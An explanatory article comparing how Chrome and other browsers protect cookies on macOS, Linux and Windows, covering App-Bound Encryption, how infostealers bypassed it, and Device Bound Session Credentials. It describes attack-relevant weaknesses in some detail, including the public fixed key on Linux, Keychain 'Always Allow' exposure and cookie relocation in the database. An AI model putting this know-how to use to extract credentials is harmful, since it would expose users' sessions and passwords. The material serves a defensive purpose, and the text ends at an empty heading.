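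To test whether people would give a website access to a folder, the researchers ran a paid online study disguised as a questionnaire about web use. Of 38 participants with valid responses, 23 returned their answers by granting folder access, although they could have uploaded a single file. Half of the participants completed the combination of steps that a more powerful version of the attack would require. Seven knew that browsers keep profile data only on the local computer, while 14 thought it was in the cloud and 17 thought both.

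The researchers didn't attack anyone in this study, and people paid to follow a website's instructions may be more cooperative than usual. But the result makes it hard to treat the permission prompt as a reliable defence. When the researchers reported the problem, Chromium's security team agreed to add the missing folders to the list. The team's FAQ still says that gaps in the list aren't security bugs, because the list is an extra precaution and the user has to choose the folder.

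Chrome's developers have nonetheless kept adding defences that their threat model doesn't require, including newer ones aimed specifically at infostealers. In practice, the threat model mainly shows researchers which failures Chrome will treat as security bugs. A defence may protect users quite well, even though someone who reports a way around it might be told that the browser is working as intended.

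Firefox protected cookies least, but its security team was the most receptive to the researchers. The team said it had tried encryption before and was considering extending it to more of the profile. It was concerned about where to keep the keys and how much encrypting an entire profile would slow the browser.

The researchers' prototype doesn't fully resolve either concern. The user enters a key, and the prototype decrypts the profile, starts the browser, and encrypts everything again when the browser closes. The decrypted profile stays on disk while the browser is open, which for many developers is the whole working day. The researchers suggest that browser makers could keep the decrypted version in memory instead. They also want profiles tied to one machine so that a copy is useless elsewhere, but then a user couldn't simply copy her profile to a new laptop.

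## How Chrome encrypts cookies on macOS, Linux and Windows

Chrome encrypts cookies in much the same way on every desktop system, but how easily another program can get the key depends on the operating system. On a Mac, the user may have to approve the program's request for the key, while on some Linux machines the key is a publicly known constant.

### What Chrome encrypts

Chrome's cookie file is a small database with one row per cookie. According to Somé and Durumeric, the columns hold the site that set the cookie, the cookie's name and value, and settings such as Secure and HttpOnly. Chrome encrypts only the value. Someone who copies the file without the key can't use the sessions in it, but can see which sites have set cookies and may be able to guess from the names which cookies keep the user signed in. For the developer with the failing test, the file would show which cloud provider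 and webmail service she uses.

According to a comment in Chromium's cookie code (2014), the browser encrypts cookies on desktop systems because these, unlike Android and ChromeOS, don't already protect the whole profile. The code now covers ChromeOS too. Encryption thus partly substitutes for the separation between apps that desktop systems mostly lack.

On macOS and Linux, Chrome encrypts cookie values with AES, a standard method that uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. The key is 128 bits long, so there are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible keys, far too many to try. Anyone who wants to read the values has to find the key or get Chrome to decrypt them.

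One component handles encryption for the whole browser. Chromium's *OS Crypt Async* describes how this component takes keys from one or more providers and gives "encryptors" to the parts of the browser that need them. A process that receives an encryptor can decrypt anything the component has encrypted, including data other than cookies. Brave is also built on Chromium, and its *Sensitive data storage* lists passwords alongside cookies and web sessions. A program that gets the key to read cookies may therefore be able to read saved passwords too, and those remain useful after the sessions have ended.

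Each encrypted value begins with a short tag that identifies the key, so Chrome can switch to a new key or method and still read data encrypted with the old one.

Google's *Improving the security of Chrome cookies on Windows* (2024) describes the key stores as the strongest techniques each operating system offers. Before releasing a secret, the Keychain on macOS checks which program is asking, while DPAPI on Windows checks only which user the program is running as.

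### macOS: a secret in the Keychain

To get its key on a Mac, Chrome looks in the Keychain for an item named "Chrome Safe Storage". If the item doesn't exist, Chrome generates 128 random bits and saves them under that name for reuse, as the Keychain code in Chromium (2025) shows. Other Chromium browsers have their own items, such as "Chromium Safe Storage" and "Brave Safe Storage", so one browser's secret doesn't unlock another's cookies.

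Chrome derives the key from the secret using PBKDF2, a standard function that turns a password into a key by repeating a calculation. The key-provider code in Chromium (2025) sets the number of repetitions to 1,003. The repetition slows down anyone trying to guess a weak password, but it adds little here because nobody could guess 128 random bits. The cookies are safe only as long as the secret stays in the Keychain.

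The Keychain is an encrypted database. Microsoft's *macOS Platform APIs*, a guide for developers of an AI agent called Entrabot, says that the user's login password protects the items on disk and that the login keychain unlocks when the user logs in. The login keychain is a file in the Library folder of the home directory. It normally holds Chrome's secret, because Chromium uses the default file-based keychain on macOS, according to Chromium's *apple_keychain.h*.

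A program that can read the whole home directory may therefore be able to copy the keychain file along with the cookies. It still needs the login password to read the secret, but a thief with a copy of the file can try to guess that password on another machine. So the random secret is only about as safe as the login password, and many people choose one that is quick to type.

While the user is logged in, the keychain is unlocked, and the item's access list protects the secret by determining which programs can read it without the user's approval. macOS identifies programs by their code signatures, which are cryptographic marks that show who made a program and whether anyone has changed it since. According to a comment in Chromium (2017), the Keychain uses an app's "designated requirement" as the access list for an item. This rule defines which signatures count as the same app, so an updated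 Chrome still qualifies. Another program can't gain access by calling itself Chrome, because it doesn't have Google's signature.

The rule applies to Chrome too. The 2017 code prepared for a change in the certificate Google used to sign Chrome. Without it, the Keychain could have treated the newly signed browser as a different app. Chrome therefore read its secret, deleted the Keychain item and added it again while its designated requirement accepted both certificates. It kept a backup in case it crashed partway through, since losing the secret would have made the user's saved passwords unreadable.

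Apple's *Keychain data protection* describes a stricter arrangement, in which only apps from the same developer can share a keychain item and code signing enforces the limit. Chrome's item is in the older kind of keychain, where the user can give access to a program from any developer, so its protection depends partly on how the user answers a dialog.

### What happens when another program asks

When a program that isn't on the access list requests Chrome's secret, macOS normally shows a dialog asking the user whether to allow access. Chromium used to trigger this dialog because macOS treated it as a separate app from Chrome, even though the two share most of their code. Mentovai (2014), in *Chromium builds shouldn't ask for access to Chrome's own secure data*, quotes the message that Chromium "wants to use your confidential information stored in 'Chrome Safe Storage' in your keychain", though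 Apple may have changed the wording since then. Mentovai's change gave Chromium its own keychain item.

The message names the program and the item but doesn't mention cookies or signed-in accounts. Even the colleague who reviewed the change asked about passwords, and Mentovai replied that the item wasn't a password but a key used to encrypt other data. A user who sees the dialog gets no such explanation and could easily take it for routine Chrome maintenance.

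The dialog comes from macOS, and a program can't rewrite it because, according to Chromium's Keychain code, it is beyond the application's control. A program can ask macOS not to show any dialog, but it then gets only what it could have had without the user's approval. A program may therefore have tried to get the secret even if no dialog appeared.

If the user refuses, the program doesn't get the secret. Even Chrome has no key if the user denies it access to its own item, and its code then treats the key as temporarily unavailable.

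If she agrees, she can allow the request once or choose "Always Allow", which lets the program read the item in future without another dialog. The difference between these choices is smaller than it looks, because Chrome keeps using the same secret. A program that has read it once can save a copy and use it later to decrypt new cookies from the same browser. Replacing the secret would stop this, but Chrome could no longer decrypt anything it had encrypted with the old one.

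"Always Allow" is riskiest when the program requesting access is a general-purpose tool. macOS includes a command-line program for managing the Keychain, and Microsoft describes how shell scripts can use it. The access list identifies the tool, not the script that started it. If the user chooses "Always Allow" when one script uses the tool, any other script, package or agent that can run it should be able to get Chrome's secret without a dialog.

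The same thing can happen with an interpreter, a program that runs scripts written in a language such as Python. The user may think she is approving one script when she is approving the interpreter that runs all of them. An update might end the approval, since changing a program's file can invalidate its existing permissions, according to Microsoft's guide, but it would be unwise to rely on this.

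An app running in Apple's App Sandbox can access only its own keychain items. A summary table in Microsoft's guide lists "full login keychain" access for programs outside this sandbox, but the text below it limits this access to items the user has authorised, which is more consistent with the dialog. Microsoft recommends running Entrabot outside the App Sandbox, partly because agents often need to read project and configuration files. For an agent running outside the sandbox, the user's answer to the dialog may be the only protection for Chrome's secret.

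### Linux: a keyring, if there is one

Linux has no single equivalent of the Keychain. The GNOME desktop has GNOME Keyring, and the KDE desktop has KWallet. The keyring code in Chromium (2024) also supports KeePassXC, a password manager that can provide the same service. Chrome normally chooses a store to suit the desktop environment, according to Chromium's *Linux Password Storage*, but the user can choose another when starting the browser.

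If the store is available, Chrome keeps a random secret in it, again named "Chrome Safe Storage". Chrome derives the key from this secret with one round of PBKDF2, according to Chromium's *oscrypt*. Using fewer rounds matters little because the secret is random.

A keyring often unlocks when the user logs in. If it is still locked, Chrome sends the store an unlock request, which may bring up a password prompt. Chrome then searches for its secret by labels, including the application name "chrome".

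Other programs can use the same labels. Chrome's request contains nothing like the code signature that macOS checks, so the store has no equally strong way to distinguish Chrome from another program running as the same user. GNOME Keyring generally gives secrets from an unlocked keyring to any program in the login session that requests them, without prompting the user. KWallet and KeePassXC can prompt the user first, depending on their settings.

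An unlocked keyring therefore does little to stop a program that can run commands in the user's session. If the keyring has a good password, it does help against someone who has only the files, such as a thief with a copy of a backup, and against a sandboxed agent that can't communicate with the keyring.

An older comment in Chromium describes plans to support the Secret portal, a newer desktop interface that can give an application its own secret. Under those plans, the change would take several Chrome releases, to allow time for users' stored credentials to move to the new system. This might eventually narrow the gap with macOS, but it wouldn't help on a machine with no key store.

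### The fixed key on Linux

When Chrome can't get a secret from a keyring, it encrypts cookies with a key that is the same on every Linux machine. The key appears in *os_crypt_linux.cc* (2016), a public Chromium source file that was still part of version 139. Any program that can read the cookie file can therefore decrypt the cookies without help from the operating system, so in practice they are hardly safer than Firefox's plain-text cookies.

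In comments in the source file, Chromium's developers use "real encryption" only for keys from the system's secret store and call the fixed key an "obfuscation key". Obfuscation makes data harder to recognise without keeping it secret. An agent searching the home directory for text that looks like an access token won't accidentally find readable values in Chrome's cookie file, but obfuscation doesn't stop a program written to collect Chrome's cookies. Chromium's documentation on saved passwords calls the equivalent option "plain text", which describes the protection better.

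Earlier versions calculated the fixed key from a word in the source code each time they needed it. A later change replaced the calculation with the resulting key. According to Chromium's description of the change, this did not affect security, because the same input always produces the same key.

The older key-storage code in Chromium (2016) ends up without a key store if the system has no supported one, if Chrome's settings tell it not to use one, or if the chosen one fails to start. Chrome is most likely to use the fixed key in these places:

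- **Servers.** They often have no desktop and therefore no keyring. A developer might still run a browser there for automated tests or to collect data from websites.
- **Minimal desktops.** Some Linux users put together their own desktop from small components and may never install a keyring.
- **Containers.** These are isolated environments for running software, and they usually have no access to the keyring of the machine they run on.
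- **Browsers started with basic storage.** A launch option tells Chrome to do without a keyring, even on a desktop that has one.

Chrome can fail to get the secret on an ordinary desktop too. Chromium's newer keyring code lists 21 causes, such as a disabled service or a keyring that doesn't unlock. The code also records whether the user dismissed a prompt. In version 139, Chrome encrypted new data with the fixed key whenever it couldn't get the secret, so someone who closed an unexpected password prompt could end up with weaker encryption without knowing it. The older code wrote such failures to a log, which few users read.

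One cookie file can contain both kinds of encrypted value, because Chrome uses the tag on each value to choose the key. If a developer first runs Chrome without a keyring and installs one later, some of her older cookies may stay encrypted with the fixed key until the site replaces them or they expire.

Some data may be encrypted with another fixed key, because a bug sometimes made Chrome derive the key from an empty secret. Chrome 139 tries this key when normal decryption fails so that users don't lose the data, but anyone else who has the file can also use the key to decrypt that data.

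Chromium has since rewritten the encryption component and removed the old version. The new component's fallback code (Chromium, 2024) contains the same fixed key, along with a setting that determines whether Chrome encrypts new data with the key or uses it only to read old data. The developers could therefore stop encrypting with the fixed key without making existing cookies unreadable. The fallback code alone doesn't show which option a given release uses, so anyone running Chrome on Linux without a keyring should assume that its cookies are readable.

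Chrome on macOS has a similar feature for testing, a launch option that replaces the real Keychain with a mock one. Cookies that Chrome saves while running with this option don't get the Keychain's protection.

### Windows before App-Bound Encryption

Until version 127, released in 2024, Chrome on Windows relied on DPAPI alone. Brave describes the same arrangement in its own browser. The browser stores the key that encrypts cookies in the Local State file, in the folder that contains its profiles. The key is itself encrypted, and Windows can decrypt it through DPAPI for the user who owns it. A program that copies the whole folder gets the encrypted cookies and key, but still needs DPAPI to decrypt the key.

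Google says this protects stored data from other users of the computer and from "cold boot" attacks, in which someone with physical access restarts the machine to read its data. It should also protect the data if a thief moves the disk to another computer, unless the thief has the user's Windows password.

A program that the user is running can have Windows decrypt the key, normally without a prompt. Google acknowledges that infostealers take advantage of this. Once the user has logged in with her password, her programs don't need it again, so Brave's statement to users that their data is "only decryptable with your OS password" is misleading on her own machine, though roughly true of a copy on another computer.

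DPAPI only adds a step for an infostealer on the original machine, but that step can help defenders. Google says it has provided event logs for cookie decryption, which security software can use to detect a program that shouldn't be unlocking Chrome's key.

DPAPI doesn't always tie the data to one computer, either. Some companies let employees' Chrome profiles follow them from machine to machine. Google warns that this doesn't work with App-Bound Encryption, which ties the key strongly to one machine, implying that it could work with DPAPI alone. If so, an attacker with an employee's files and Windows password might be able to decrypt the cookies on another machine.

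Google compares App-Bound Encryption to the macOS Keychain. Older versions of Chrome and some other software still rely on DPAPI alone.

### A cookie value and the site it belongs to

In Somé and Durumeric's attack, someone who could write to the cookie database didn't need the encryption key, because nothing tied an encrypted value to the website named in the same row. The attacker could edit the file to make another site's cookie appear to belong to a site they controlled. When the user visited that site, the browser decrypted the value and sent it there, as it would with any of that site's cookies.

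The researchers demonstrated this with YouTube cookies. HttpOnly didn't prevent it, because that setting was in an unprotected part of the database and the program could turn it off. They used the same weakness to get saved passwords from Chromium browsers and Firefox, which filled the passwords into a form on the attacker's page.

The attack is especially relevant on macOS because it avoids the Keychain dialog. Chrome does the decrypting and is allowed to read its own secret, so the user sees no request from an unfamiliar program. But the attacker needs write access to the profile, and the user has to visit the attacker's site.

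Checking only whether the value has changed wouldn't stop this attack, because the attacker moves the value to another site without altering it. The check also has to cover the site's identity, as the researchers recommend.

The finding applies to the versions the researchers tested, and Chromium may well have added this check since. Chromium's cookie code passes a single string to the encryption component, without the site's name as a separate input. The string could still include the name, so this code alone doesn't show whether Chromium has the check. Chromium could add it without changing how it uses the Keychain, a keyring or DPAPI. The check would stop an attacker from moving a cookie to another site, but it wouldn't stop a program that already has the key.

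### The key stores compared

The table covers Chrome's normal settings on a computer where the user has logged in. "Other programs" means programs running under the user's account without administrator rights.

| System | Where the key lives | Who can get it | Whether the user sees a prompt | What a copied cookie file is worth on another machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| macOS, Keychain | Chrome derives it from a secret in the login keychain | Chrome, and other programs the user has approved | Normally, when a program without approval asks | Nothing without the secret; a thief who also has the keychain file needs the login password |
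| Linux, keyring or wallet | Chrome derives it from a secret in the keyring | Chrome, and often other programs in the same login session | Depends on the store and its settings; usually not with an unlocked GNOME Keyring | Nothing without the secret; a thief who also has the keyring file needs its password |
| Linux, no keyring | In Chromium's public source code | Anyone | No | As much as on the original machine |
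| Windows, DPAPI alone (before Chrome 127) | In the Local State file, which DPAPI protects | Chrome and other programs | Normally not | Nothing without the key; a thief who also has the user's other files needs the Windows password |

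## App-Bound Encryption in Chrome for Windows

Until 2024, an infostealer on Windows could get Chrome's encryption key just by calling DPAPI to decrypt it. On 30 July 2024, Google announced App-Bound Encryption for Chrome 127, in which a separate Windows service checks which program is requesting the key and releases it only to Chrome. Several infostealers had bypassed this by September 2024, although Google says it still reduced theft.

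### How the service protects the key

A Windows service is a program that runs in the background, often with more rights than the user's programs. Chrome already had one with system privileges. According to Chromium's *chrome/elevation_service/README.md*, its main purpose was to repair Chrome's updater when the browser stopped receiving updates. Google then used the same service to protect Chrome's secrets.

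The service doesn't encrypt each cookie. It protects the key that Chrome uses to encrypt them, as Kaspersky's *New VoidStealer Trojan bypasses Chrome's stored data protection* explains. Chromium's *elevator.cc* (2018) contains the steps for encryption:

1. Chrome sends the key to the service.
2. The service finds out which program sent the request and records its identity.
3. It joins the identity and the key into one piece of data.
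4. It encrypts this data with DPAPI on behalf of the user.
5. It encrypts the result again with DPAPI, this time on behalf of the system account, and returns it to Chrome.

When Chrome needs the key again, the service works backwards:

1. It removes the system layer, which a program with only the user's rights can't do.
2. It removes the user layer, which it can do only for the user who owns the data.
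3. It compares the recorded identity with the program that is asking now.
4. If they match, it returns the key. Otherwise it returns an error.

Chrome's identity is stored inside both layers of encryption, so a program can't replace it with its own by editing the stored data. An infostealer also can't just call DPAPI directly as before, because only the system account can decrypt the outer layer.

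Google's own builds of Chrome also transform the key before encrypting it and reverse the transformation after decrypting it. The public source code leaves out this step, so outsiders can't tell from the code how much protection the step adds.

### What counts as Chrome

The service identifies a program by where it is installed. The validation code in Chromium (2022) takes the full path of the program file and removes the file name and details such as the version number, which leaves essentially the installation folder. Chrome therefore keeps its access when an update changes the version number in the path.

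This is a weaker identity than a code signature, because the service doesn't check who made the program. The check therefore depends on how well the program's folder is protected. Chrome is normally installed in Program Files, where Windows lets only administrators add or change files. Chromium's *chrome/browser/os_crypt/README.md* warns developers to use the check only for programs in a trusted folder like this one, because it would be trivial to bypass elsewhere.

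### What Google claimed

Google argued that getting a user to run malware would no longer be enough. The malware would also have "to gain system privileges, or inject code into Chrome", where injecting code means running its own instructions inside the browser's process. Legitimate software shouldn't inject code into Chrome, so antivirus programs are more likely to notice when malware does.

Google claimed that App-Bound Encryption makes cookie theft harder and easier to detect. It did not claim that malware could no longer steal cookies, and in its announcement it expected to work with other security specialists on "any bypasses". Google also wrote that another app's attempt to decrypt the data "will fail", but the next paragraph names the two ways around the protection, so that sentence is best read as describing an ordinary request to the service.

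The encrypted key on disk is useless on another computer, but the key can be stolen and used elsewhere once it is decrypted. The cookies themselves usually work from anywhere. Some later descriptions claim more protection than this. Duo's *Google Enables App-Bound Encryption in Chrome* says that the key "can't be stolen and used in other places", which is true only of the encrypted key.

Google used stronger language in a later post for business customers, *5 ways our enterprise browser keeps reinforcing security*, which describes access to browser data as "restricted solely to the browser itself". Infostealers had already got around that restriction by then, so the 2024 announcement describes the feature more accurately.

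### Where the protection is weak or missing

Malware that runs with administrator rights can get past App-Bound Encryption. Google points out that the feature therefore most benefits companies that don't let employees run downloaded files as administrator. Many developers are administrators of their own laptops. If one of them approves an administrator prompt for a malicious installer, the installer may have enough rights to get past the encryption.

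Chrome also doesn't use the feature everywhere. A header file in Chromium (2022) lists the exceptions. If Chrome is installed for a single user instead of the whole computer, the feature isn't available at all. This is probably because a single-user copy sits in the home directory, where any of the user's programs could change it. In the following cases, Chrome may still be able to decrypt older data but shouldn't use App-Bound Encryption for new data:

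- The browser or its data folder isn't on a local disk.
- The data folder isn't the default one.
- The user's Windows or Chrome profile moves between computers.
- An administrator has switched the feature off.

Profiles that move between machines are an exception because the system layer ties the encryption key to one machine. So a developer who restores a backup of her profile on a new laptop would probably have to sign in to her websites again.

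Companies can turn off App-Bound Encryption with the ApplicationBoundEncryptionEnabled policy. At first, Chrome kept using it to encrypt new data on computers that already had the feature, even after the policy turned it off. Chromium's *Never encrypt with app-bound if not fully supported* records the fix, which applies the policy to new data immediately and keeps old data readable.

Switching off App-Bound Encryption brings back the weakness it was meant to fix. Microsoft's *Enable Application Bound Encryption*, which documents the same policy in Edge, warns that "unknown and potentially hostile apps" can then retrieve the encryption keys. Microsoft advises turning it off only for compatibility, such as when another application has a legitimate need for Edge's data or the data has to be portable between computers.

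When a check fails, Chrome writes event 257 to the Windows Application log. Google added the event to help companies find incompatible software, but it could also alert security staff to a program that shouldn't be requesting Chrome's key. The service's own warning includes the path of the program it refused. Malware that gets around the check may not cause a failure, so the absence of these events is weak evidence that the key is safe.

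### Data and browsers covered by late 2026

Chrome 127 protected only cookies. Google planned to add passwords, payment data and "other persistent authentication tokens" in later releases.

App-Bound Encryption now very probably protects saved passwords. Google's post for business customers names them, and a 2025 post by one of Chrome's security developers refers to "cookies and credentials". The evidence for payment data and other tokens is weaker. Velasco, in *VoidStealer Malware Slips Past Chrome's Defenses And Rips Credentials At Scale*, lists both as protected in 2026, but the list closely matches Google's original plan and may just repeat it.

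Edge supports App-Bound Encryption on Windows from version 127 but not on macOS, according to Microsoft's documentation. Kaspersky reports that three other Chromium browsers, Brave, Opera and Vivaldi, also support it. But Brave's help page on stored data still describes the older method, which uses DPAPI, so either that page is out of date or Kaspersky is wrong about Brave.

App-Bound Encryption requires the browser to install a service with system privileges, so using Chromium's code isn't enough. According to Chromium's documentation, only Google Chrome builds install this service. That text seems to predate App-Bound Encryption and may no longer be accurate, but smaller Chromium browsers may not have the feature.

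### How infostealers responded

App-Bound Encryption had a precedent in February 2020, when Chrome 80 changed how it protected saved passwords and broke several infostealers for weeks, according to Risky Biz News' *Stealer devs bypass Chrome's new cookie protection*. Google considered even that short disruption worthwhile.

For roughly two months, App-Bound Encryption left many infostealers with cookies that they couldn't decrypt. In September 2024, the developers of Meduza, WhiteSnake, Lumma, Lumar, Vidar and StealC told their customers that they had a way around it. CyberInsider's *Malware creators claim they bypassed Chrome's latest cookie protections* names Lumma as the first, on 12 September, with an update for all customers on the 18th. BleepingComputer puts Meduza and WhiteSnake slightly before Lumma.

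Independent researchers confirmed some of the malware developers' claims to have bypassed App-Bound Encryption. One researcher found that Lumma could collect cookies from Chrome 129, then the latest version. By 25 September, another had confirmed the same for Lumma and Vidar. Malware developers do have an obvious reason to exaggerate, and one group boasted that it had needed only ten minutes to bypass the encryption.

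Lumma's developers also advertised that their method didn't need administrator rights. Lumar at first required administrator rights, but its developers soon found a method that needed only the user's own rights. So limiting administrator rights, although still useful, was not enough to stop these versions.

Google replied on 25 September that attackers were moving, as it had expected, to more visible techniques "such as injection or memory scraping". Memory scraping means reading secrets from a running program's memory. In its July announcement, Google had predicted injection but hadn't mentioned memory scraping. The reply was still consistent with Google's main argument that attackers would have to do something easier to detect.

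The best evidence that the feature helped is *Changes to remote debugging switches to improve security* (Harris, 2025), which reports a "substantial reduction in this type of account hijacking". Harris, who works on Chrome's security, wrote it six months after the first bypasses, so the benefit seems to have lasted beyond the initial disruption. But he gave no figures and didn't explain how Google measured the reduction, and nobody outside Google can check it.

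Infostealers have continued to adapt to Chrome's changes. Chrome 144 introduced a new version of the service's interface in January 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fake Claude Code Page Pushes PowerShell Stealer at Devs* (2026) describes an infostealer whose developers had adapted to it within 60 days. The security company Ontinue traced the infostealer to fake Claude Code installation pages, which appeared as sponsored results in searches for installation instructions. The malware took cookies, passwords and payment data from several Chromium browsers.

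That campaign shows that a developer could lose her sessions by installing a coding agent from the wrong page, without any fault in the agent itself. It also somewhat supports Google's point about detection, because the malware contained a coding error that security software can use to recognise it.

Another infostealer, VoidStealer, is a bigger problem for Google's argument. Its developers, who rent the malware to other criminals, began advertising a new bypass in March 2026. Velasco reports that the bypass is stealthier than earlier methods, which were effective but easier for defenders to spot. If malware can get the key quietly, App-Bound Encryption still makes some work for the malware's developers, but the people who rent the malware don't have to repeat that work.

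As recently as October 2026, Antipov (2026), in *CastleStealer пробил защиту Chromium*, reported that another infostealer had broken through Chromium's protection. Google has meanwhile begun to protect sessions with DBSC, which makes a copied cookie less useful instead of trying to prevent the copying. DBSC reached Windows users in Chrome 146, according to Privacy Guides' *Google Chrome Adding Protection Against Cookie-Stealing Malware* (2026).

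### The restriction on remote debugging

Remote debugging lets another program inspect and control Chrome. Developers use it to debug websites and run automated tests. Harris reported that attackers had increasingly used it to extract cookies after Chrome introduced App-Bound Encryption, although people had discussed the technique since 2018.

Google responded in Chrome 136, which reached the stable channel on 29 April 2025, according to Google's *Chrome 136* (2025). Chrome now ignores the launch options for remote debugging if they apply to its default data folder. To debug remotely, a developer has to choose another folder, which has a different encryption key, so the debugging session can't decrypt the cookies from everyday browsing.

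Google's *Chrome 136 Enterprise and Education release notes* (2025) say that this change applies to macOS and Linux as well as Windows, but not to Chromium or Chrome for Testing, a version of the browser for automated tests. Those two still allow the old behaviour, so they are a poor choice for everyday browsing.

A separate folder helps only if the developer keeps her own accounts out of it, for example by using test accounts. If she signs in to her company's cloud console there to reproduce a bug, any program that can start Chrome with that folder may be able to debug the session. On Windows, the new cookies also wouldn't have App-Bound Encryption, because the folder isn't the default one, so her debugging profile would be less protected than her normal one.

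Google has since offered a tool that connects a coding agent to the copy of Chrome a developer already has open, as described in *Let your Coding Agent debug your browser session with Chrome DevTools MCP*. The developer first has to enable remote debugging in Chrome, then approve the connection in a dialog. Malware can't count on her doing either, but if she does both, the agent may be able to act in her signed-in sessions without reading the cookie file or obtaining the encryption key.

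### Is it like the macOS Keychain?

Google compares App-Bound Encryption to the Keychain because both tie data to an application, not just to a user. The comparison is fair as a description of their purpose. On either system, an unfamiliar program can copy Chrome's cookie file but can't normally get the key by requesting it. Neither system can hide the key from Chrome, which has to hold it in memory to use it.

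App-Bound Encryption identifies Chrome by its folder, while the macOS Keychain checks Chrome's code signature. Malware with administrator rights could change the folder, but it couldn't give itself Google's signature.

App-Bound Encryption returns an error when another program tries to read Chrome's cookies. Unlike the Keychain, it shows no dialog, so a hurried user can't approve access by mistake. This is less convenient for someone who wants a backup tool or script to read her cookies.

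App-Bound Encryption also protects copied files better than the Mac keychain does. A thief can open a copied keychain with just the login password, but on Windows the thief also needs the system account's secret from the original machine.

macOS includes the Keychain, which any application can use. On Windows, Google had to build App-Bound Encryption as a service for its own browser. The service has to defend Chrome's process on an operating system that lets a user's programs interfere with one another fairly freely. Google seems to see this as a limit on what a browser maker can do alone, since it called for "stronger app isolation primitives" from operating systems in its announcement.

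Chrome on Linux has no equivalent of App-Bound Encryption. The build file in Chromium (2024) restricts the code to Windows without giving a reason. The design depends on DPAPI, a Windows feature, so Google couldn't reuse it unchanged. Something similar looks possible, because Linux has folders that only an administrator can change and can run services with system privileges. But Google would have to store the system's secret another way and make the service work across many distributions, including on computers with no desktop or keyring. It may have decided this wasn't worth the effort, given that its announcement was about infostealers attacking Chrome users on Windows.

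## Binding a session to one device

App-Bound Encryption and the operating systems' key stores limit which programs can read a cookie. With Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC), a copied cookie still works for anyone who has it, but only for a few minutes, and getting the next one requires a private key that stays on the user's device. This stops most thieves who take cookies to another computer. It does much less against a program that stays on the user's own machine, as a coding agent normally does.

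### Why protecting the cookie isn't enough

In their April 2026 announcement, Ackerman and colleagues write that software alone can't reliably prevent cookie theft on any operating system. Browsers keep cookies in files and memory, and sophisticated malware on the machine can read both.

Birgisson and Monsen, two Google engineers, had made a similar argument in *Device-Bound Session Credentials* (2023), their slides for a working group of the W3C, the main standards body for the web. They trace the problem to the cookie itself. A browser can only store a cookie and send it back, so it needs the actual value, which it can't protect from malware with the same privileges. With a private key, the browser needs only signatures, and a better-protected part of the computer can make those without giving the browser the key.

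The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) on Windows PCs and the Secure Enclave on Macs can each create a key and sign with it without letting ordinary software copy it.

Google's statement is about malware already running on the computer, so it doesn't make cookie encryption pointless. It fits what happened to App-Bound Encryption, which several infostealers bypassed within about two months.

### The protocol, step by step

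W3C's *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025) is the draft specification, and all three of its editors work at Google. Suppose the developer's code host supported DBSC. Her browser would register the session when she signs in:

1. She enters her password and second factor as usual. The site's response includes a header that invites the browser to register a bound session, normally with a challenge, which is a value for the browser to sign.
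2. Chrome has the TPM or Secure Enclave create a key pair. The private key makes signatures, and the public key lets anyone check them.
3. Chrome sends the site the public key and the signed challenge.
4. The site checks the signature and stores the public key with her session. It returns a short-lived cookie and a list of the cookies that Chrome must keep up to date.

From then on, Chrome renews the cookie whenever it runs out:

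1. Before sending a request, Chrome checks whether it has the short-lived cookie. If not, it holds the request and contacts the site's refresh address.
2. The site sends a new challenge.
3. The TPM or Secure Enclave signs it, and Chrome returns the signature.
4. The site checks the signature against the stored public key and sends a new cookie. Chrome then releases the request it was holding.

The developer doesn't have to do anything during a renewal. Chrome can also renew the cookie shortly before it expires, and the site can send the next challenge in advance, which saves a round trip.

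Signing every request would be too slow. W3C's *Device Bound Session Credentials explainer*, written by the protocol's designers, cites Chrome's measurements of TPMs, in which half of signatures took up to 200 milliseconds and 95% took up to 600. With a short-lived cookie, one signature covers several minutes of browsing, but the cookie is still a bearer credential between renewals.

Each session has its own key, so a site shouldn't be able to use the keys to tell that two accounts are used on the same laptop. The browser must also delete the keys when the user clears the site's data.

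Earlier designs put the proof in the encrypted connection between browser and server. Calif's *A history of device bound cookies* describes one, Channel ID, in which each machine had its own public key and proved possession of the matching private key while setting up the connection. The explainer says that a similar proposal, Token Binding, can be hard to integrate because some sites handle encrypted connections far from the code that manages sign-in. With DBSC, a site changes its sign-in code and adds addresses for registration and refresh, while the rest of the site keeps checking cookies.

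The W3C's Technical Architecture Group, which reviews new web features, preferred a lower-level design to this one and objected most to letting the browser start the renewals. In the *Intent to Ship* discussion (Chromestatus, 2026), Yasskin explains that the group predicted a system tailored to its first partners would be easier for them to adopt but harder to adapt later. Birgisson replied that a company with many applications behind one sign-in system couldn't feasibly rewrite them all, and that smaller sites depend on frameworks that couldn't make the switch for them. Chrome released the feature with the disagreement unresolved.

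### A cookie copied at minute 0

The explainer's example is a cookie that expires after ten minutes. Suppose malware copies the developer's cookie just after Chrome receives it and sends it to a thief's computer.

- **Minute 5:** The thief's copy works, because the cookie is still valid.
- **Minute 10:** The cookie expires. By about this time, the developer's browser has signed a challenge and received a new one.
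- **Minute 15:** The server refuses the thief's copy. The thief can ask for a new cookie but can't sign the challenge, because the private key is in the developer's laptop. She is still signed in and has noticed nothing.

If the malware copies the cookie at a random moment in its lifetime, the thief can use it for five minutes on average. A site can reduce this time by shortening the cookie's lifetime. Scott Helme, who runs the security service Report URI, suggests three to five minutes at most (*Device Bound Session Credentials making stolen cookies useless*).

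A prepared thief can still do damage in five minutes, for example by downloading private code or changing an account setting that outlasts the session. But collecting sessions now and selling them later becomes much harder. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, says stolen credentials have significant trading value when they last a long time and thieves can move them to another machine.

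According to the explainer, DBSC should also help when a server accidentally logs cookies. The support files in the 2023 Okta breach were a similar leak. If the sessions in them had used ten-minute cookies, most of the tokens would probably have expired before the intruder opened the files.

The result at minute 15 depends on the site as much as on the browser, because the server itself has to enforce the ten-minute limit and ask for the signature. Asking for the signature is optional in the explainer.

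Many sites will keep an older, long-lived cookie alongside the new, short-lived one. According to Google's *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)*, a guide for web developers, Chrome sometimes falls back to the long-lived cookie when it can't use the short-lived one, such as when DBSC relies on a third-party cookie that the user has blocked. If the site accepts the long-lived cookie alone, it will presumably accept a stolen copy too.

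Implementation mistakes can be hard to notice. Helme's *Everything I learned shipping Device Bound Session Credentials* describes one at Report URI, which at first kept the key information in the same record as the rest of the session. When a user's next page loaded just after sign-in, the server could overwrite the record and erase the binding. The session then reverted to an ordinary bearer session, with no error in the logs.

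### Which browsers and sites use it

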